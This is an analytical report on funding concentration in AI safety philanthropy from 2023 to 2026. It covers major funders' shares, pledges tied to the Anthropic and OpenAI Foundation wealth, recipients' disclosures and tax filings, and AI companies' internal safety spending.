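The ratio might be imprecise, since it compares two different years and the climate figure is a wide range. But the funder had no reason to inflate the AI total, because the post argues that AI safety is underfunded and a smaller total would have helped its case. With an AI total of $232.7 million, climate philanthropy is 39 to 64 times as large. It therefore seems more likely that the estimate covers more kinds of work than that it is badly wrong. Either way, the estimate should stay out of the series unless someone can count the largest funder's grants on the same basis.

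### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not enter new causes by default. It wanted to support fewer strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in its work on global catastrophic risks.

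According to Todd, the areas that lost support included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, the rationality community and outreach to high school students. He estimated that groups in these areas faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round but allocated over $19 million, partly in response to these funding gaps.

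The withdrawal had a large effect on those groups but a small one on the field-wide share. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Five percent of that is about $30 million, and some of the work they dropped was on animal welfare. Even if Good Ventures had cut the full $30 million from AI safety and nobody had replaced it, the cut would have lowered Open Philanthropy's 2024 share only from 75% to 72%.

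Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It became open to recommendations on digital minds and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't expect this to change much, since it was already sending such proposals to other donors. In an appeal to those donors published the same week, it still gave conservative policy groups as an example of work that might not suit Good Ventures.

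### 2025: everyone grows

Coefficient Giving provided 72% of AI safety funding in 2025, based on the figures in Manifund's mid-2026 bulletin. Allowing for errors, its share was probably between 60% and 73%. Replacing the bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving's funding, $400 million, with the funder's own figure, $351 million, gives 70%.

The largest funder more than doubled its commitments that year, but other funders also committed more, so its share did not rise noticeably. The fairest comparison includes only funders with an estimate for both years.

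| Funder | 2024 ($m) | 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, own figures | 168 | 351 |
| Longview | 30 | 60 |
| SFF, AI grants only | 13.2 | 29.4 |
| AISTOF | 10 | 10 |
| LTFF | 4 | 3 |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 6 |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **74%** | **76%** |

A two-point change is well within the error of these estimates. Part of SFF's increase comes from the broader definition of AI work used in the 2025 count. If the stricter definition were applied to SFF, Coefficient Giving's share would rise slightly more.

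### 2026: the projections

Manifund's bulletin also estimates what each funder will give in 2026.

| Grantmaker | Expected ($m) | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 56% | Its own forecast |
| Longview | 350 | 20% | Twice the first-half rise in a counter on its website |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 14% | Early grants and its plan to give $1bn to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 100 | 6% | A job advertisement |
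| SFF | 30 | 2% | Middle of its planned range of $20m to $40m |
| Lightcone Commons | 20 | 1% | Expected size of its first round |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 1% | Estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | under 1% | Twice its first-half grants |
| BlueDot Impact | 4 | under 1% | Its own plan |
| **Total** | **1,780** | **100%** | |

The top share falls from 72% to 56%, and the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 2.6. But the combined share of the four largest funders (CR4) is 95.5%, almost the same as the year before. Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic would together supply 39% of the money, compared with 23% from the second, third and fourth largest funders in 2025. A project that none of the top four will support would have only the remaining $80 million to compete for.

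Coefficient Giving's row is the best supported. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was on track for that amount, having committed $352 million in August alone, more than in the whole of 2025. A few very large grants can dominate a month, so nobody expects the annual total of more than $4 billion that twelve such months would give. It had recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as it committed to AI safety in all of 2024. Without this grant, its projected share for 2026 would be 52%.

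The funder attributes its growth mainly to its beliefs that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that new donors will soon enter the field, so it wants organisations to have the staff and plans to use the new donors' money well. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Most of the grants above $20 million that the funder has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A further jump in the last months of the year is possible but not certain, because staff time remains the funder's main constraint.

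Other rows have newer evidence too. SFF recommended about $63 million in its main round, twice the bulletin's estimate, although not all of it is for AI safety or certain to be paid. Lightcone Commons' tentative list for its first round totaled about $24 million, and Mowshowitz did not expect the second round to finish until January 2027. The table below changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Change to the projection | Total ($m) | Coefficient Giving's share |
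|---|---|---|
| None | 1,780 | 56% |
| SFF gives $63m | 1,813 | 55% |
| Longview directs nothing more after June | 1,607 | 62% |
| OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 1,530 | 65% |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $500m to AI safety | 2,030 | 49% |
| Coefficient Giving commits $1.5bn | 2,280 | 66% |
| Coefficient Giving commits $1.5bn and the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 2,030 | 74% |

Large multi-year awards don't explain the fall in Coefficient Giving's share. Combining 2025 and 2026, which smooths out the timing of every funder's approvals, gives it a share of 60%.

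Good Ventures' share of AI safety donations may already have dropped below half. To reach 50% of the projected total, it would need to supply at least 89% of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. If outside donors supply a fifth of that $1 billion, matching their share across all causes in 2025, Good Ventures' share of the total would be 45%. Including Moskovitz's $29 million through SFF would add about one percentage point.

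### The OpenAI Foundation's first large grants

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the most uncertain in the 2026 table. The foundation had barely funded AI safety before 2026. In 2024 it gave $7.6 million in total, including the two safety grants already mentioned. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Observer reports that $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits under a programme for community organisations. That leaves roughly half a million dollars for everything else, so the bulletin's estimate of about zero for the foundation's 2025 AI safety grants is right.

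The foundation has promised far more than it has granted so far. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that this commitment had no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation added a shorter-term target of at least $1 billion. Observer reports that this target is for 2026, while WTOP reports that it covers the next year, which would run into 2027.

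By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. These totals cover every cause, including life sciences and disease research, which are a major priority. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits that work on local services, the arts and journalism. That money doesn't belong in an AI safety total.

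Even within the AI resilience programme, safety spending has to be separated from other spending, because the programme covers natural pandemics and young people's use of AI as well as model safety. The bulletin's figure of $250 million is right only if a quarter of the foundation's $1 billion is AI safety money, and nothing published so far confirms or rules out that fraction. The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board in September 2026, which may make it more interested in AI safety but doesn't count as funding.

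Grants from OpenAI the company should not go in the foundation's row. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* covers one such grant from February 2026, to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI announced the grant as its own, so it counts as company money unless a tax return later shows that the foundation paid.

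### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same pledges at about $38 billion, using a valuation of $380 billion. The pledges nearly tripled in value between March and November, but that increase did not itself bring charities any money.

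Anthropic plans a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic and can give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of AI policy work. It mentioned AI's effects on jobs as a possible focus, and said its AI safety and interpretability research would continue inside the company. The fund may therefore give little to independent safety groups. Because Anthropic will own the fund, a strict count by owner would classify its grants as company money.

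Employees are a more likely source of AI safety donations in the near term. Anthropic matches gifts of shares with shares of its own, at a rate of three to one for early staff, and says about half of its employees take part. If an early employee gives $1 million of shares and the company adds $3 million, a table of donors should list $1 million under the employee and $3 million under the company. Many of these gifts go into donor-advised funds, where the money can stay for years before any reaches a charity.

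Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so the listing itself can't have had much effect on grants in 2026. But some could sell earlier, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Donating 5% of that to AI safety would have provided $300 million, about as much as the increase expected at Longview in 2026. This doesn't prove the two are connected, but it shows that even a small fraction of this wealth is large compared with the field's funding.

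Adding pledges to grants would inflate the totals. Suppose a founder pledges $100 million, puts $40 million of it into a donor-advised fund, and the fund pays $5 million to a safety lab. The field has received $5 million, but adding all three amounts gives $145 million. For the largest sums, the table below lists pledges, transfers into funds, and grants separately.

| Money | Size | Stage in early December 2026 | When it could count as AI safety funding |
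|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112bn | Promised | When the founders, or funds they give to, make AI safety grants |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75bn | Planned | If it chooses to support independent safety work |
| Anthropic employees' donor-advised funds | Unknown | Given away, but not necessarily granted | When an account pays a safety organisation |
| Anthropic employees' locked shares | Unknown | Still owned by staff | After spring 2027 at the earliest |
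| OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI | $167bn at the end of 2025 | Owned by the foundation | When the foundation makes AI safety grants |
| OpenAI Foundation's recent commitments | $1bn | Approved and partly paid | Already, for whatever part is AI safety |

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. The founders' pledges don't require them to fund it, and one co-founder's early gift is apparently going to a government savings programme for American children. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. In Stan's report, Berger projects about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If 2.7% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, it would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

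Rules about independence may also limit where the money goes. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that outside bodies with no financial interest in the company review its safety claims. Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, as saying that the company's employees could become major donors to such reviewers. A reviewer that relied on those donations would have a conflict of interest, even if the donors no longer owned shares. Transformer also suspects that groups campaigning to slow AI development will receive little. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which may affect Transformer's account of who stands to gain.

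New donors might still leave grant decisions to Coefficient Giving. If the founders gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $280 million a year. Adding this to the 2026 projection would cut Coefficient Giving's share as a grantmaker to 49% if the founders used other advisers, or raise it to 62% if they all relied on Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' share as a donor would fall in either case. Transformer names Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as other organisations that could advise the founders. Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

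### The four years together

The ranges below come from the tests above and, for 2025, from the simulation and input limits used for the concentration figures. The estimate of Good Ventures' share assumes that outside donors supplied 15% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money in 2023 and 2024 and 20% in 2025 and 2026. The top of each Good Ventures range assumes they supplied none. The 2024 row leaves out the climate comparison, which would raise the total to as much as $750 million.

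| Year | Field total ($m) | Coefficient Giving's share | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 (80–176) | 57% (46–78%) | 49% (39–78%) |
| 2024 | 233 (88–233) | 72% (50–87%) | 61% (42–87%) |
| 2025 | 554 (427–684) | 72% (60–73%) | 58% (48–73%) |
| 2026, projected | 1,780 (1,530–2,530) | 56% (49–74%) | 45% (39–74%) |

The rise from 2023 to 2024 comes partly from a change of method, because the 2023 figure relies on the public database and the 2024 figure on the funder's own total. With the same corrections applied to 2023, and the guessed $20 million from missing funders, Coefficient Giving's share that year would be 69%. There is better evidence for the fall in 2026, but it depends on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation giving roughly what Manifund expects.

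## Checking the result against the recipients' accounts

So far the figures come almost entirely from the people who give or direct the money. Adding up what AI safety organisations report receiving gives a second estimate from different records, which can reveal donors the first one missed.

The calculation needs two numbers for each organisation i: its income yᵢ and the fraction fᵢ of that income that came from donor A. A's share of the whole group's income is

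Σ fᵢyᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Suppose funders' lists show $100 million of grants, including $60 million from funder A. The recipients' accounts also show $60 million from A, but their donations total $120 million because $20 million came from people who aren't on any list. A's share falls from 60% to 50%.

The compiler has to subtract sales and government contracts from each organisation's income to match a philanthropic total, but should include them when measuring how much one organisation depends on A. Recipients also pay each other. METR, for example, paid Epoch AI to develop a software engineering benchmark, so adding the two organisations' full incomes counts some of METR's donations twice.

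### Epoch AI's funding page

Epoch AI's *Our funding* is the most useful of these pages because it lists gifts of $70,000 or more, nearly all with the donor, month and amount. It marks three gifts as coming from donor-advised funds, including $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025. Tax returns would normally show such gifts under the host charity's name.

Coefficient Giving's gifts to Epoch AI for 2025 add up to $8.57 million. Epoch AI (2026) reports raising $10.3 million from donors and clients that year, so Coefficient Giving supplied 83% of that. This is close to the 80% that Todd thought was common among Good Ventures' grantees.

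The $10.3 million was 40% more than in 2024, so the 2024 total was about $7.4 million. Coefficient Giving's $4.1 million was 56% of that. The page lists only one other gift in 2024, $80,000 from Sentinel Bio. The remaining $3.1 million or so presumably came from smaller donors and from clients such as OpenAI, which commissioned a mathematics benchmark. Counting only the listed gifts would put Coefficient Giving's share at 98% instead of 56%.

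The 2025 figures fit together less well. The gifts with published amounts total $9.96 million, which leaves about $350,000 from a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size, small donors and all the paying clients combined. That seems too little for 13 commissioned projects and consultations, so some of the client income may belong to another year.

Epoch's page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million over three years that the funder announced. The page probably records only the first annual instalment, which would explain the $45 million difference between the two records.

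Epoch's tax return could record the grant in a third way. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026), an organisation using accrual accounting reports the present value of a multi-year grant in the year it receives the award. Under that rule, Epoch would report nearly all of the $68 million in 2026.

### What Schedule A proves about large donors

US charities report their major donors to the tax authority on Schedule B of Form 990, but the public copies for charities other than private foundations leave out the names. The public file of MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, omits Schedule B entirely.

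Schedule A is more informative. Charities use it to show that their support is broad enough to avoid the rules for private foundations. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains that a charity generally needs at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public. The charity adds up each private donor's gifts over those five years and counts them as public support only up to 2% of its total support.

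MIRI's figures for 2020 to 2024 are below. The threshold is calculated from the total support.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts counted | $16,327,484 |
| Total support, including investment and other income | $18,068,990 |
| 2% threshold | $361,380 |
| Gifts above the threshold, added across donors | $4,378,600 |
| Public support | $11,948,884 |
| Public support as a share of total support | 66.13% |

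If only one donor passed the threshold, that donor gave $4,378,600 plus the first $361,380, or about $4.74 million, which is 29% of the gifts counted. If ten donors passed it, they gave a total of $8.0 million, or 49%. The return therefore shows that at least 29% of the counted gifts came from private donors above the threshold, and that no single one of them gave more than 29%.

Although 66.13% of MIRI's total support counts as public, this does not prove that small donors gave that share. Public support includes the first $361,380 from every large donor, plus all gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities, which are exempt from the 2% limit. A community foundation that hosts donor-advised funds can be a publicly supported charity, so if Good Ventures' money reached MIRI through one, the whole grant might count as public support.

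The funder's records could test this. An EA Forum entry puts Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI at almost $15 million by June 2022, including some from before 2020. If MIRI received more than $4.74 million of that in 2020 or later, part of it must either have come through an exempt charity or be missing from the calculation.

A much larger gift is almost certainly missing from the return. In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Buterin. Together they exceed everything the return counts for all five years. The most likely reason is that the form excludes "unusual grants". The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* explains that such grants are left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the public support percentage, so a very large donation can have little effect on it.

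If the return left out the entire anonymous gift, adding it back gives that donor 49% of MIRI's gifts over the period, or 43% if Buterin's gift was missing too. Both figures are well above the 29% limit, so a low reading on Schedule A can't rule out a dominant donor.

Comparing percentages from one year to the next can also mislead. MIRI's percentage was 74.27% on the previous return, but each new return drops the oldest year and adds a new one, so the percentage can fall even if every donor gives as before.

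One year's income can be a poor guide to who pays for an organisation's work. MIRI received about $596,000 in gifts in 2024 but spent $6.5 million, drawing mostly on its reserves. A donor who gave half of that year's gifts would have paid for less than 5% of the spending, while gifts from earlier years covered much of the rest. Adding up several years of income reduces this problem.

The missing details exist in charities' own records. Tax990's *How do I need to calculate Part II, Line 5* tells charities to keep a list of every donor above the threshold and the amount each gave, but not to file the list, since the tax authority might make it public. An organisation could publish the amounts without the names, which would be enough to calculate the largest donor's share.

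### What organisations disclose

Most organisations publish less than Epoch. The table below combines funding pages, tax returns and press reports.

| Organisation | Period | Income | Largest funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | About $7.4m | 56% (Coefficient Giving) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | $10.3m | 83% (Coefficient Giving) |
| MIRI | 2020–24 | $16.3m in gifts, or $32m–36m with those apparently left out | Probably 43–49% (anonymous donor) |
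| FAR.AI | 2025 | Over $30m in commitments | Unpublished |
| METR | 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished; Coefficient Giving not named |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished; reported $36m grant from Coefficient Giving |
| Transformer | 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished; "primarily" Coefficient Giving |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 2023–25 | Unpublished | Unpublished; at least 13 donors |

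Only Epoch's figures come directly from a named funder's gifts and a stated total. The sample is too small to confirm the field-wide share, since Epoch's $8.57 million is 2.4% of what Coefficient Giving reports committing to AI safety in 2025. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, because groups that evaluate AI companies have a particular reason to show they are independent.

METR names more than a dozen supporters on its website, but Coefficient Giving isn't among them. The list ends with "many others", so Coefficient Giving may still have given money, but its absence from the list makes a dominant share unlikely. METR's first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, which METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes as a collaborative funding initiative. To find the original donors, a compiler would have to trace that money back another step.

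A list of philanthropic funding also leaves out some of METR's support. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It doesn't publish the value of that access, which someone would have to pay for if the companies stopped providing it.

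Recipients also influence the data by refusing donors. An earlier fundraising appeal in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* said METR would accept gifts from AI company employees if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses all donations from employees of leading AI companies, so Anthropic's staff will contribute none of its income even if they become major donors to the field.

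Redwood's entry comes from the headline of Stan's article, which describes the lab as running on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving says it awarded Redwood more than $70 million over two years, so the $36 million may be one year's portion. Neither amount can be converted to a percentage of Redwood's income without knowing the total, though the headline implies that the lab depends heavily on the grant.

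Coefficient Giving's share of the funding for Transformer, a news publication about AI, depends on whether Transformer is counted alone or with its parent, Tarbell. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder but that Tarbell has a range of others. A primary funder usually provides more than half of the money, though it might only be the largest source. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 11 funders without amounts. The list is incomplete, because Transformer's own disclosures also name Longview and an individual donor, Jeff Kaufman.

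FAR.AI names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, among its principal supporters. CSET has received money from Coefficient Giving, so the four may not be independent sources. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting to for-profit AI developers, which funders' lists can't show.

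Anonymous gifts are also easier to find in what recipients publish. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists 12 contributors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000. Three of them are anonymous cryptocurrency investors, one of whom gave in 2026. A compiler can't tell whether that person also funds other groups, but can add the gift to the field total once MIRI publishes the amount.

All these checks have to wait for the recipients' accounts. MIRI signed its 2024 tax return in November 2025 and plans to publish its audited accounts for 2026 in late 2027. Some groups have no separate return because their money passes through a university or a fiscal sponsor. Epoch, for example, became an independent nonprofit only in early 2025.

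### The typical organisation and the typical dollar

The share of all recipients' combined income that comes from A is a *dollar-weighted* figure, so large organisations dominate it. The median of the individual shares fᵢ shows how much the median organisation depends on A. The two figures can differ greatly, as in these two hypothetical fields with the same five organisations.

| Organisation | Income ($m) | From A in field 1 ($m) | From A in field 2 ($m) |
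|---|---|---|---|
| V | 60 | 48 (80%) | 12 (20%) |
| W | 10 | 2 (20%) | 9 (90%) |
| X | 10 | 1 (10%) | 8 (80%) |
| Y | 10 | 1 (10%) | 8 (80%) |
| Z | 10 | 0 (0%) | 7 (70%) |
| **Dollar-weighted share** | | **52%** | **44%** |
| **Median share** | | **10%** | **80%** |

In the first field, A supplies more than half of the money, but four of the five organisations would survive fairly easily if A left. In the second, A supplies less than half, but four of the five would keep only 30% of their income or less without it.

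The dollar-weighted share and the median share could both be high in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's largest recent awards went to a few organisations, which raises the dollar-weighted share, and smaller groups may depend on its funding just as heavily. Finding the median would require funding data from a random sample of organisations, including those that get nothing from Coefficient Giving.

### When grantees limit a donor's share

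Coefficient Giving's remark that many top grantees want only a minority of their money from one source complicates the reading of these percentages. If an organisation accepts at most a fraction c of its income from A, then A can give no more than

c / (1 − c) × the organisation's other income

With a limit of 40%, for example, each dollar from someone else lets A give about 67 cents. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, which likewise tie the amount it gives to the amount others give.

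Suppose A's share of an organisation's funding is limited to 50%, and the organisation raises $5 million from A and $5 million from other donors. If the other donors cut their giving to $3 million, A can also give only $3 million. The organisation has lost $4 million, but A's share is still 50%. A stable share near the limit is therefore weak evidence of how much A wanted to give, and it can hide how much the organisation depends on its other donors.

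An organisation may also meet its target while depending more on A than it appears to. Suppose A gives it $4 million directly, other donors give $4 million, and a fund that gets half of its money from A gives $2 million. A's direct share is 40%, and its look-through share, which includes its money that came through the fund, is 50%. Tarbell's funders, for example, include the EA Infrastructure Fund, which got most of its own money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

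Epoch gets 83% of its money from Coefficient Giving, so at least one large grantee relies on it for most of its funding. A survey should ask organisations whether they limit this share, whether the limit is binding and whether they count money that arrives through intermediaries.

### The income HHI in nonprofit research

Nonprofit researchers often apply the HHI to a single organisation's income rather than to a whole field. They usually divide the income into types, such as donations, government funding, fees and investment returns. A high result indicates that the organisation relies on one type of income. Researchers use the index to study whether charities with more varied income are more financially secure.

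MIRI got 58% of its 2024 income from investments, 39% from gifts and 3% from other sources. Its HHI was 0.49, equivalent to about two equal sources of income. But earlier donors had supplied much of the money it invested, so investments and gifts were less independent than they appear from the index.

The main criticism of this measure is that its categories can hide how concentrated a charity's funding is among donors. A charity funded entirely by 1,000 equal donors scores 1, the maximum, as does a charity funded entirely by one donor. A charity that gets half its money as a grant from one company and half as fees from the same company scores 0.5. Splitting a category into smaller ones also lowers the score, even if the charity's finances don't change.

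Another objection is that a lower score isn't always better. Each new source of income takes staff time to find and manage, so a small research group may be better off with one reliable donor than with ten short contracts.

For AI safety organisations, an HHI across individual donors and clients would be more useful than one across types of income. Epoch's HHI for 2025 is about 0.70, or an effective number of 1.4, based on the gifts it lists and treating the small remainder as many tiny sources. Most other organisations don't publish enough for the same calculation.

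## Adding what AI companies spend on safety themselves

AI companies employ many safety researchers, but the philanthropic totals leave out their salaries. Adding the companies' internal spending lowers Coefficient Giving's 2025 share from 72% to between 27% and 66%. The range is wide mainly because outsiders know little about how much computing power the companies devote to safety.

### Arguments for and against counting it

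The companies study many of the same questions as nonprofits. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He also credits Anthropic with significant work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If an Anthropic researcher moved to a nonprofit and did the same work on a grant, the philanthropic total would rise even though the field had gained no research.

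Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

The main argument against counting this money is that nobody outside the company can apply for it. The company chooses the research questions and can close a team at any time. Some of the work is also product development. Human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as safer, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to pay for it even if nobody there had worried about extreme risks.

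Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. An estimate of who pays for the world's safety research has to include the companies. A nonprofit that wants to know who could replace its largest donor should ignore their internal budgets, however large. It is best to list internal spending in its own row and calculate the philanthropic share without it.

### McAleese's 2023 method

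McAleese asked what it would cost to fund the safety teams of four companies if they were nonprofits. His method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many people work on each company's safety team.
2. Multiply by the median gross salary.
3. Double the result to cover benefits, payroll taxes, offices, travel and some compute.
4. Add up the four companies.

| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Contribution ($m) |
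|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |

A simulation over these ranges gave an estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Doubling wages to estimate total expenses is a rule of thumb based on two tax returns, in which total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. Using MIRI's ratio would lower the estimate to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to $53 million, so the choice of multiplier matters almost as much as all the other inputs together.

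### Newer headcounts

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 10 at Conjecture and 5 at Meta. The companies don't publish what they pay these people. At the 2023 costs per person, and assuming $600,000 per person at Meta, the 100 staff would cost about $51 million a year.

The 2025 analysis's count of 40 people working on safety at Anthropic is probably too low. In 2023 Anthropic had 164 employees, and about 15% of them worked on safety, taking the middle of McAleese's range. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives a headcount of about 5,300 by September 2026, and 40 people would be less than 1% of that. The count is a year older than the headcount, but a count that misses people is a more likely explanation than such a large fall in safety's share of the staff. One commenter on the analysis objected that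 many people do safety research without calling it that. The author agreed, and said the count would leave out researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives a much higher rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

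At $600,000 each, 373 people cost $224 million, more than four times the narrow figure. OpenAI accounts for almost two thirds of the gap between the two headcounts, with 15 people in the narrow count and about 200 in Olson's. Disagreement about who works on alignment is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so Olson probably included other kinds of safety work, such as preventing misuse of current products. Mentat complains that Olson's count has no clear definition, so it is best used only as an upper estimate of staff numbers.

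### Compute

McAleese thought his estimate was conservative because it didn't account for companies spending much more on compute than nonprofits do. This omission matters more now that AI systems can do some of the research.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. They closed 97% of the performance gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. At $600,000 a year each, their week cost about $23,000. A headcount would include the two researchers but not the agents, which did better for less money. Anthropic chose to publish this example, so it may not be typical.

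In September 2026 Anthropic published its first figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the company called these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

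To turn the percentage into dollars, a compiler also needs to know how much compute went to research:

safety compute = C × r × s

where C is the total compute bill, r is the fraction spent on research rather than on serving customers, and s is safety's fraction of the research compute. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The table uses 6% for s and tries three values of r.

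| Research's fraction of the compute bill | 2025 ($m) | 2026, doubling the first half ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 110 | 269 |
| 50% | 220 | 537 |
| 75% | 330 | 806 |

Even the smallest of these amounts is more than four times the $24 million that 40 safety staff would cost. The 2025 column assumes that the July 2026 percentage also held a year earlier. The 2026 column is probably too low, since the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, the 2026 compute bill would be about $29 billion, and the middle row would rise to $880 million.

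OpenAI has published no comparable percentage. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025 and that close to half, or about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. If half of the money paid to Microsoft was for research compute, and 6% of that compute was used for safety, OpenAI's safety compute would have cost about $510 million, or $85 million if the share was 1%. These estimates don't include Google DeepMind's compute.

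### Grants and credits for outsiders

Money that a company gives to outside researchers is much closer to philanthropy, because people can apply for it. OpenAI's $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants were open to academic labs, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began with $10 million in October 2023, mainly for evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). McAleese describes the fund as company money, but philanthropists also contributed. If they gave $3 million of the $10 million, for example, only $7 million would belong in the company row.

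Pooled funds make it harder to separate company money from other donors' money. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies. Manifund notes that nobody has published a breakdown by funder. OpenAI announced that it gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund, but the other companies' contributions are unknown.

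These programmes change Coefficient Giving's field-wide share less when the philanthropic total is larger. McAleese counts $12.9 million for Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund in 2024. Adding that to the $88.3 million of philanthropic funding he lists lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 63%. Adding it to the broader total of $232.7 million, which uses Coefficient Giving's own figure for its grants, lowers the share from 72% to 68%.

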